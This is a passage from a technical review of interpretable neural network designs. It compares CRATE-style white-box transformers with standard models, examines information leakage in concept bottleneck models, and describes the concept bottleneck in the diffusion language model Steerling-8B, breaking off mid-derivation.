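CRATE-α gains 1.9 points from Base to Large at patch size 8, while the original CRATE gained 0.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that CRATE-α scales much better than CRATE. They may well be right, but the original Base and Large models were trained without ImageNet-21K, so part of the improvement in scaling could come from the data.

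The closest comparison with a standard network is at Large size, where CRATE-α reached 84.6% and the standard transformer 85.2%, with similar computation and almost identical speed. Yang and colleagues see the gap narrowing with size, since CRATE-α Base with 16 × 16 patches was 2.8 points behind the standard Base model's 84.0%. However, they gave the Large network images 336 pixels across instead of 224 for this test, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

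The Huge model, with 526.8 million parameters, was trained differently. It learned to match images with their captions, using DataComp-1B, a very large collection of captioned web images. It then classified ImageNet photographs by picking the category name that matched best, without any training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy on this zero-shot test was 72.3%, 2.5 points above the Large model's. The text half of the system was an ordinary pretrained transformer whose weights stayed fixed. A standard Huge vision transformer did better than CRATE-α, although its training differed in several details, such as a larger batch and more varied image augmentation.

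### Language models

The performance gap is clearer in text. The figures below are validation losses on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Yang and colleagues report the results for CRATE and CRATE-α, and Wu and colleagues report those for ToST, which replaces pairwise attention with averages. Both papers use GPT-2 as the standard transformer, with a loss of 2.85 in one and 2.84 in the other.

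| Network | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 2.85 |
| CRATE Base | 60 million | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α Small | 57 million | 3.28 |
| CRATE-α Base | 120 million | 3.14 |
| ToST Base | 110 million | 3.20 |
| ToST Medium | 304 million | 2.88 |
| ToST Large | 655 million | 2.72 |

CRATE-α's loss is 0.29 higher than that of GPT-2 at about the same size, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4.3%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues ran out of time and computing resources, and stopped training CRATE-α Base after 55% of the planned training and CRATE-α Small after 80%. Full training would probably have narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much. CRATE-α Small still beat a slightly larger CRATE that had trained for longer, which is better evidence for the new block than the ImageNet comparison between networks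 of very different sizes.

ToST Base's loss is 0.36 higher than GPT-2's, and ToST needs about two and a half times GPT-2's parameters to come close to the same loss. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2's training settings throughout without tuning them for ToST, so better settings might lower its loss. On texts of 8,000 tokens, however, ToST Base takes 46% of the time and 24% of the memory of the standard model. ToST's loss falls steadily with size, but the table has no standard models of 304 or 655 million parameters for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrows.

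The attention-only transformer of Wang and colleagues helps separate the effect of CRATE's attention from the effect of removing the MLP. They trained versions with CRATE's attention and with ordinary attention, and tested them on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 Base got 40% right. The version with ordinary attention got 38% with 122 million parameters. The version with CRATE's attention got 25% with 102 million parameters and 29% with 182 million.

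So on this task, using the derived attention lowered performance a lot, while removing the MLPs lowered it only a little. A likely reason is that a CRATE head can pass on only the coordinates it used to compare tokens, which is a serious restriction when the answer depends on something mentioned several sentences earlier. CRATE-α has the same restriction. Work on text continues, and the March 2026 edition of the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues adds a derivation of CRATE for sequences in which each token may use only earlier ones.

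### Newer image models, and the largest so far

ToST does better on images than on text. Trained only on ImageNet-1K, it reached 77.9% accuracy with 22.6 million parameters and 80.3% with 68.1 million, 1.9 and 1.5 points behind the standard transformers trained with the stronger recipe. Wu and colleagues also measured ToST's compression objective on 1,000 images and found that it mostly fell from layer to layer. As with CRATE, each layer has its own matrices, so this measurement doesn't isolate what the attention block contributes.

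Removing the sparse coding block lowered accuracy on images. After training on ImageNet-21K, the attention-only transformer with CRATE's attention reached 71.7% on ImageNet with 22 million parameters, while a CRATE model with 39 million parameters reached 79.5%.

AoT-ADMM, from August 2026, recovers much of this loss at small scale. Bai and colleagues trained it without labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then trained only a linear classifier on top. With 14.4 million parameters, it scored 88.88% on CIFAR-10 and 63.54% on CIFAR-100, nearly matching a CRATE model with 21.4 million parameters (89.18% and 63.56%). Wang and colleagues' attention-only transformer, which is the same size as AoT-ADMM, scored 84.20% and 57.48%.

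In another experiment, Bai and colleagues replaced every MLP in a standard vision transformer with a bare ReLU, which removed two thirds of its parameters, and trained the result partly on the outputs of a small pretrained transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 93.58% to 93.67%. Since removing the MLPs didn't lower accuracy, small-image benchmarks like this one may not show much about what a design will need at larger scale.

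The largest derived model so far is ToST Large, with 655 million parameters, followed by CRATE-α Huge with 527 million. The derivation of ToST Large covers only the attention block, and even that block uses a freely trained output matrix in place of the derived one. For comparison, a standard vision transformer had reached 22 billion parameters by 2023. AoT-ADMM is much smaller, with fewer than 15 million parameters, and all its experiments ran on a single graphics processor.

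### Can a person see meaning in the attention maps?

CRATE's designers argue that it learns concepts people would recognise, even though its derivation doesn't specify any. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), Yu, Chu and colleagues trained CRATE only to classify images. They then mapped how strongly the class token, an extra token used to predict the image's class, attended to each patch near the end of the network. The maps often outlined the main object.

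To measure this, they turned the maps into masks and compared them with the object outlines in a standard dataset, PASCAL VOC 2012. The score is the area the mask and the true outline share, as a percentage of the total area they cover, so a perfect mask scores 100.

| Network | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | with labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Standard | with labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
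| Standard | DINO, without labels | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE's attention maps are clearly better than those of a standard transformer trained the same way, with labels. A standard transformer trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses pictures without labels, does better still. Yu and colleagues claim only that architecture can produce this effect without DINO's complicated training, and their results support that. The results don't establish that a network needs derived layers to have readable attention maps. CRATE's lead over the standard transformer trained with labels also falls from 9.8 points at the Small size to 4.4 at Base.

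Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with CRATE-α on COCO, a harder dataset of everyday scenes. They used MaskCut, which groups patches with similar features into objects, without further training. Average precision, again out of 100, was 0.4 for a standard Base model trained with labels, 1.0 for CRATE Base, 1.1 for CRATE-α Base and 1.4 for CRATE-α Large. They describe this as preserving and even improving CRATE's interpretability. The models rank as they hoped, but all four fail on nearly every object. Under a more lenient rule that accepts masks with 50% overlap, the scores are still 0.7, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.7, in the same order.

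These segmentation scores may also be a weak defense of CRATE-α's changes to the sparse coding block. Yu and colleagues attribute the segmentation largely to CRATE's shared query, key and value matrix, which CRATE-α did not change.

A tidy representation also doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the object rather than the background. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using the coding-rate objective behind ReduNet. In the training set, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. On test birds with the wrong background, accuracy was 46.84%, slightly worse than guessing, and for waterbirds on land it was 10.90%. The dataset is designed to expose this weakness, and networks trained in the ordinary way can fail in the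 same way.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the failure can come from the objective itself. In a simple two-class model, a representation that uses only the background can come arbitrarily close to the objective's best possible value, yet a classifier built on it gets almost every answer wrong once the backgrounds switch. This is possible because the objective rewards putting classes in separate subspaces, whatever feature separates them.

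### Are the neurons of CRATE language models easier to explain?

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested CRATE language models with 1 to 12 layers and up to 81.2 million parameters. Their sparse coding block uses an overcomplete dictionary and two ISTA steps, as in CRATE-α, but has no separate output dictionary or residual connection. They compared each model with a GPT-2 of the same depth and width, after training both on 100 to 160 billion tokens.

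One language model reads passages that activated a neuron and writes an explanation of the neuron's activity. Another model uses only that explanation to predict the activity on each token. The neuron's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, where 100 is perfect. Bai and Ma used three versions of this test with different passages. One mixes the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones, another uses only random passages, and the third, from Anthropic, uses much shorter passages and favours rarely active neurons. Each cell gives CRATE's average score, then GPT-2's.

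| Layers | Strongest and random | Random only | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

Bai and Ma highlight an improvement of up to 103%, which comes from the six-layer models on random passages. CRATE also scores higher in every other comparison except those with a single layer. But from three layers to twelve, its lead shrinks on all three measures and nearly disappears on two. CRATE's own scores also fall. This is the wrong direction for a design that is supposed to stay readable, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend, particularly as the networks also become six times wider between three layers and six. Scores are low for both architectures,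 so most of the explanations predict very little.

CRATE predicts text less well than GPT-2, as Bai and Ma acknowledge, but this doesn't seem to be why its neurons are easier to explain. Halfway through training, when its predictions were even worse, its neurons were harder to explain than at the end. Size doesn't explain CRATE's advantage either, since the 12-layer CRATE scores higher on all three measures than the 6-layer GPT-2, and both have about 81 million parameters.

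Adding a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc tool, raised GPT-2's result on Anthropic's version of the score by 38.1 points, while CRATE's architecture gave it a lead over plain GPT-2 of about two points at most. CRATE also gained 34.8 points from an autoencoder, so its built-in sparsity had not made the post-hoc method redundant. On the longer passages, however, CRATE alone scored higher than GPT-2 with an autoencoder. Bai and Ma found that the autoencoder's advantage on short passages shrank in deeper layers, but they checked this only in networks with up to three layers.

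CRATE has a practical advantage over sparse autoencoders as well. An autoencoder reconstructs a network's internal vectors imperfectly, so steering a model through it introduces errors. It also has to be trained, which took Bai and Ma a day for one layer with 3,072 neurons. CRATE's sparse code is part of the network's own calculation, so an engineer can change it directly without reconstruction error. The neurons in an ordinary MLP have the same advantage.

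## What does a concept bottleneck guarantee, and what leaks through it?

CRATE's derivation gives every layer a mathematical role but doesn't tie any variable to a concept that people would recognise. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, most of the network is ordinary and may be as hard to understand as any other, but all information about the input has to pass through a short list of variables with names such as "bone spur" or "red wing". A smaller network then predicts the answer from those variables alone.

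### Concepts first, then the label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the old idea of predicting concepts first and then predicting the answer from those concepts. It had become less popular because ordinary neural networks were more accurate. One of their tasks was grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays. A network g turns the X-ray x into ten concept values, ĉ = g(x), for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second network f turns those values into a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). To convert an existing network, a designer resizes one layer to one neuron per concept and adds a loss that penalizes wrong concept values.

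Every training example therefore needs both a label and a set of concept annotations. There are two losses, one for the concepts and one for the label, and Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- **Independent training.** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential training.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted concepts.
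- **Joint training.** Both learn together, with a total loss equal to the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. If λ is small, the label loss can reshape the concept variables.

Their other task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes. The X-ray column in the table gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. For the ordinary network, the last column shows how well linear probes could recover the concepts afterwards.

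| Network | X-ray error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

There was no performance gap on the X-rays, and a gap of 2.4 to 6.8 points on the birds. But the bird data made the method look better than it would on most real tasks. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a correct list of attributes nearly always identifies the species, and few real tasks come with such a complete list.

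The main attraction was that a person could correct the network while using it. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that value, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using the true values. Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training did best, because f had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

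That last result shows a limit of what the design guarantees. The label depends on the input only through ĉ, so anyone can calculate exactly how the output will respond to a changed concept value. This causal faithfulness holds by construction, but semantic faithfulness does not, because the concept loss only trains each variable to predict its concept. A variable that can take any value between 0 and 1 can also encode a lot of other information.

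### How a "4" detector can tell odd from even

Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, and it outputs only two scores, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". Someone then shows it the other eight digits and trains a second network to decide from the two scores whether each digit is odd or even. The second network can succeed even though neither concept applies to any of these digits. The invented scores in this table show how.

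| Digit | "Is a 4" | "Is a 5" | Sum | Guess: odd if the sum exceeds 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | odd, right |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | odd, right |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | odd, right |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | even, wrong |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | odd, wrong |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | even, right |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | even, right |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | even, right |

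The rule gets six of the eight digits right. It works because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the score reflects how much a digit resembles a 4 as well as whether it is classified as one. All sixteen concept predictions are correct, since every score is far below one half, so this network's measured concept accuracy would be 100%. Rounding the scores to yes or no would make all eight rows identical, and the second network could then only guess.

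A truthful correction can also make a correct guess wrong here. If a person changes the 9's first score from 0.12 to 0 because a 9 is not a 4, the sum drops to 0.02 and the guess changes from odd to even.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained the concept detector before the parity classifier, which reached 69% accuracy. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with different digits and a simpler classifier. Their accuracy was 67.3% with the detector's raw scores and 50.5% with rounded scores. In another version, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, first trained the detector on images of 4s and 5s, and counted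 any parity accuracy above 50% as leakage.

Leakage occurs even with sequential training, which was supposed to prevent it by never giving the concept detector the task labels. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it records the input's position along the direction that crosses the boundary. In their digit images, that direction happened to line up with the main way the images vary, and the position along it is enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

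Soft concept scores can leak information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through images of 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s and treated each boundary as a concept. With one such concept, parity accuracy was 59.2% using soft scores and 55.8% using the true yes/no answers. With a hundred, the figures were 92.4% and 78.3%, so the gap grew from 3.4 points to 14.1. Leakage doesn't explain the 78.3%, because the true answers contain no information beyond their own concepts. A long enough list of concepts can describe the data well even if none of them is relevant to the task, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

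### Other concepts, the task, and ways round

A variable may legitimately carry some information about another concept. For example, a gull with a white belly is also likely to have grey wings, so the true value of one attribute helps to predict the other. It becomes leakage when the variable predicts the other concept better than the true label of its own concept would. A variable can also leak surplus information about the task itself, as in the parity example.

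Third, a network can be deliberately built with a path that bypasses the concepts, usually called a side channel. In this report, a residual channel is any path that lets information reach the output without passing through a concept. Residual channels don't directly corrupt the concept variables, but they remove the guarantee that the prediction depends only on concepts.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows the first two kinds of leakage together. The label was positive if at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, but the bottleneck had variables for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the third concept decides, and a guess is right half the time, so an honest predictor can't exceed 75%. Jointly trained bottlenecks got more than 90%. They had smuggled in the missing concept, which could be predicted from either variable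 with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Adding a spare variable for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The two named variables still leaked, and what the spare variable learned changed from run to run. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method Rudin helped develop, which makes the concept variables uncorrelated. They could still predict each of three concepts from any of the network's variables. Part of the reason is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, a variable that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it.

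### Measuring leakage

Two papers from 2025 measure leakage with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each predicted concept with the true one. Their score for leakage about the task is

[I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y), or zero if this is negative

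Here I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. A similar score measures leakage between concepts by comparing how much information two predicted concepts share with how much the true ones share.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, look at the whole bottleneck at once. They measure what the predicted concepts add for someone who already has all the true ones:

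I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses. In the invented digit table, the true concepts are all "no" and reveal nothing about parity, while the rule is right three times out of four on each side. The rule therefore provides 0.19 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine parity, all of it leakage. This whole-bottleneck measure can also detect information that appears only when several variables are combined, which Parisini and colleagues' task score would miss. But Makonnen and colleagues validated their measure mainly on artificial data with known amounts of leakage. The estimate generally moved in the right direction, but it depended on the choice of classifier and was sometimes negative, which a true quantity of information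 cannot be.

Parisini and colleagues tested more realistic cases, including birds and skin lesions. In their clearest example, two networks that differed only in λ classified simple rendered scenes. Both got every label right and, after rounding, every concept. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the network with λ = 0.1 still got every label right, but the label accuracy of the network with λ = 0.01 fell by 67 percentage points.

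Across eight datasets, their task score also correlated with the accuracy lost under full correction. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure. For networks with hard yes/no concepts, the new scores were close to zero, as they should be.

They then looked for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and training often failed when λ was above about 10. Concept variables that could take any value leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a task that isn't linear in the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. Designers choose linear predictors so that people can read the weights, but if the predictor is too simple for the task, the concept variables can learn to encode the missing complexity, which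 the weights don't show.

These experiments vary the training method, the concept list and the type of variable, but not the size of the network, so they don't show whether leakage gets worse with scale.

### Incomplete lists, hard concepts and embeddings

The most direct remedy for leakage is to pass the label predictor only a yes or no for each concept. If the label predictor is also trained independently, it learns from the true concepts and cannot learn a hidden code. This combination comes closest to what the design seems to guarantee.

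How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends on which concepts its list leaves out. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from two datasets and trained a predictor on the true values of the rest. Accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% on skin lesions. More training on the images wouldn't help a strict bottleneck recover that loss, because the remaining concepts don't contain the missing information.

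Hard concepts also discard genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and hard ones 51.9%. As a compromise, they ran the concept detector many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer, and passed on the share of yes votes. This recovered 95.2% accuracy on that dataset while keeping the parity test at 50.2%. But that share can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it could carry other information about inputs close to the boundary.

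Concept embeddings go in the opposite direction. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

vector passed on = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

A person who corrects the concept sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The model computes both vectors from the input, and they can contain almost any information from it, which is why these models stay accurate with incomplete concept lists. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts contributed little to it. Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage between concepts in ordinary bottlenecks, but it usually increased that leakage in the embedding models that Parisini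 and colleagues tested.

Correcting a concept in an embedding model can also improve the prediction even when the concept is barely relevant. Training often includes random corrections, which reward the network for putting better information about the label into whichever vector matches the true concept. A later correction selects that vector and so improves the prediction. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets. In such a model, a successful correction isn't good evidence that the variable represents the concept it is named after.

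### The case that there was never a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires variable zⱼ to contain everything needed to predict concept cⱼ, but the objective doesn't penalize it for containing more, so a variable that encoded the entire image could satisfy the loss perfectly. Calling the layer a bottleneck is therefore misleading, because the objective limits the number of variables but not their contents.

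Their repair adds a penalty, weighted by a setting γ, for anything in zⱼ that the true concept doesn't explain. For a yes/no concept, training pulls the variable towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise to it. In the digit example, values of −2.0 and −4.6 become "4" scores of 0.12 and 0.01 when converted to probabilities. The penalty would pull both values towards −3, and the noise would blur any remaining difference.

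Almudévar and colleagues tested the repair by leaving relevant factors out of the concept list and measuring how much information the bottleneck still carried about them. In the table, leakage is the percentage of uncertainty about a missing factor that the bottleneck removes, after accounting for the information the true concepts provide. "Repaired" refers to results with the strongest penalty.

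| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, repaired | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple scenes | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, simple scenes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, a standard concept bottleneck identified shapes almost perfectly from concepts that support only 25% or 30% accuracy, so most of its success came through leakage. The repair eliminated the leakage without changing concept accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty removed only about a twentieth of the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is harder to remove when images are varied. Their repaired models responded better to corrections than standard ones, which sometimes got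 worse when someone corrected many concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts most of these facts but rejects the conclusion. It argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can name every relevant concept in advance. A strict bottleneck must then be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model for the sake of its explanations. The paper concludes that leakage of task-relevant information is necessary and should be controlled.

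Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The leaked information must make up for what the concept list lacks, and each concept's own contribution must stay in the known part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage both, training adds a loss for wrong labels when all the named concepts have their true values, which trains the label predictor to use corrected values. The loss directly encourages only the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that the second follows because leaving a concept where corrections put it is simpler for the network than encoding it again elsewhere.

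The main test was bird identification using only 22 of the 112 attributes. One network had 500 unlabelled variables in addition to the 22 named ones, in effect a large residual channel. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra variables. The two networks predicted the concepts about equally well, and the one with extra variables also improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concept predictions. A network of this kind had hardly responded to corrections when trained without the added loss.

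Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two networks' weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too. But the comparison covers only five weights per species, and 500 smaller ones can add up to a lot. The leaky model was 26 points more accurate than the strict one, and no named concept accounts for that gain.

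### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that standard concept bottlenecks leak, and that removing all leakage lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. They disagree about what a concept variable is for. Almudévar and colleagues think its value should represent one concept, and changing it should change only that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga judges a network by whether it predicts accurately and responds sensibly to corrections, and considers an explanation useful even if it covers only part of the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely give a testable definition of interpretability.

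That complaint applies to some of the literature, but semantic faithfulness can be tested, for example with the leakage measures. Correction results are a weaker test, since embedding models may respond well to corrections because of leaked information. The answer also depends on the user. A birdwatcher who wants a better identification may be content with the leaky model. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on the photograph's background can't find out from the 22 named concepts, because the other 500 variables may encode it. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

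The two papers may differ less in practice than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra variable for relevant information that the concepts omit, so that the named variables can stay free of it. Espinosa Zarlenga's best example also puts this information in separate variables. With either design, an auditor could at least learn how much of a prediction the concepts explain, provided that the named variables are free of other information and someone measures what passes through the rest.

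Moving the extra information into a side channel doesn't restore the original guarantee, because the side channel may duplicate a named concept, as Koh and colleagues warned in 2020. If it does, setting the concept "bone spur" to "absent" changes one copy of the information and leaves the other in place. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) regularizes the side channel to discourage the network from relying on it too heavily. It also removes connections that a designer considers meaningless, so that the class "T-shirt", for instance, may depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes". This blocks some routes for leakage, but a permitted variable can still carry information beyond the concept it is named after.

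They define leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the example with a missing third concept, any accuracy above 75% would be leakage. Accuracy above this limit proves leakage, but a model can leak and still score below it if its concepts are inaccurate and hidden information makes up part of the lost accuracy. They exempt models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed the limit.

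### When a model supplies the concept labels

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer designs use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Some use CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "black wings". Others prompt a model with a direct question about whether the concept is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting annotations with those of experts, using the same expert-written list of concepts for every method.

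Label quality varied widely. On bird images, 97% of the attributes the model Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of those present. On simple rendered shapes, no model did well on both measures, perhaps because the images were unlike its training data. The next table compares two designs that use machine-made labels with a standard bottleneck trained on expert labels. Label quality is an F1 score (which combines precision and recall), concept quality is an average AUC, and leakage runs from 0 to 1. Some of the AUCs are below the 0.5 that guessing would normally give, so they are safer for ranking the designs than as absolute values.

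| Task and design | Label quality | Concept quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes, label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrity faces, expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrity faces, VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds, expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds, VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

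On the faces, where the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, the machine-labelled network had much worse concepts but was the more accurate of the two, so comparing accuracy alone would have favoured it. Machine labels didn't always increase leakage, since the expert-labelled bottleneck leaked more on birds.

Debole and colleagues used fairly small vision-language models to keep costs down, and larger ones may well annotate better. But better annotations would not remove leakage, which also appeared in all three networks trained on expert labels. Developers often have a language model write the concept list too, and the original experiments with these designs on birds used up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that such long lists improve accuracy even when many entries mean nothing, just as a hundred random boundaries improved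 accuracy in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with digits.

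## Can a concept bottleneck be built into a large language model?

The concept bottlenecks described so far mostly sort images into classes, so a short list of concepts can be enough. A language model has to score about 100,000 possible tokens at every position, in text on any subject, and no ready-made list of concepts covers that range. Early designs for text were limited to narrow tasks. Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write concepts, such as "sport" and "business", for individual datasets of reviews and news stories. Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and others had already worked on bottlenecks for models that generate data. They added unnamed variables alongside the named concepts to carry whatever the list missed, and later applied the idea to a language model for protein sequences. According to Madsen and colleagues, all of these models were much smaller than their own,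 Steerling-8B, and had far fewer concepts.

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B fills in blanks. During training, Madsen and colleagues replaced a random share of the tokens with a mask marker, and the network had to predict the missing tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 mask markers and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. Madsen and colleagues chose this type of model, called a diffusion language model, partly for interpretability. To measure how much a word in the prompt mattered, an engineer has to compare the output with and without it, and a network trained on masked text has already learned to handle missing words.

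### Where the 33,000 concepts came from

A trillion tokens is too much text to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used other models. First, Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote short tags for 44 million passages of a few sentences each, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 concern AI alignment.

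A much smaller network then learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. Its labels are only moderately accurate. Mistral rated them 2.94 on average, compared with 3.62 for its own original tags, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is weakly present in the passage and 3 that it is moderately present. People who checked small samples of the tags and concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

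Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names made sense to people. For 100 of the concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators who saw only these words rated them as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of ratings, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how they were chosen.

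So Mistral named the word lists at least as well as people did. But the lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B. The study therefore supports the labels as descriptions of the data, but it doesn't show whether the variables inside the trained model match those labels.

### Splitting the last hidden state

Steerling-8B's backbone, the ordinary transformer layers that come before the bottleneck, produces a vector h for each token. A standard model would compare h directly with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

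h = k + u + e

The known part, k, is the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1 that a small network computes. The unknown part, u, is computed the same way from about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, e, is what remains after subtracting k and u from h.

The score of a possible next token is the dot product of h with that token's stored vector, w, so it splits into three parts as well:

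score = w·k + w·u + w·e

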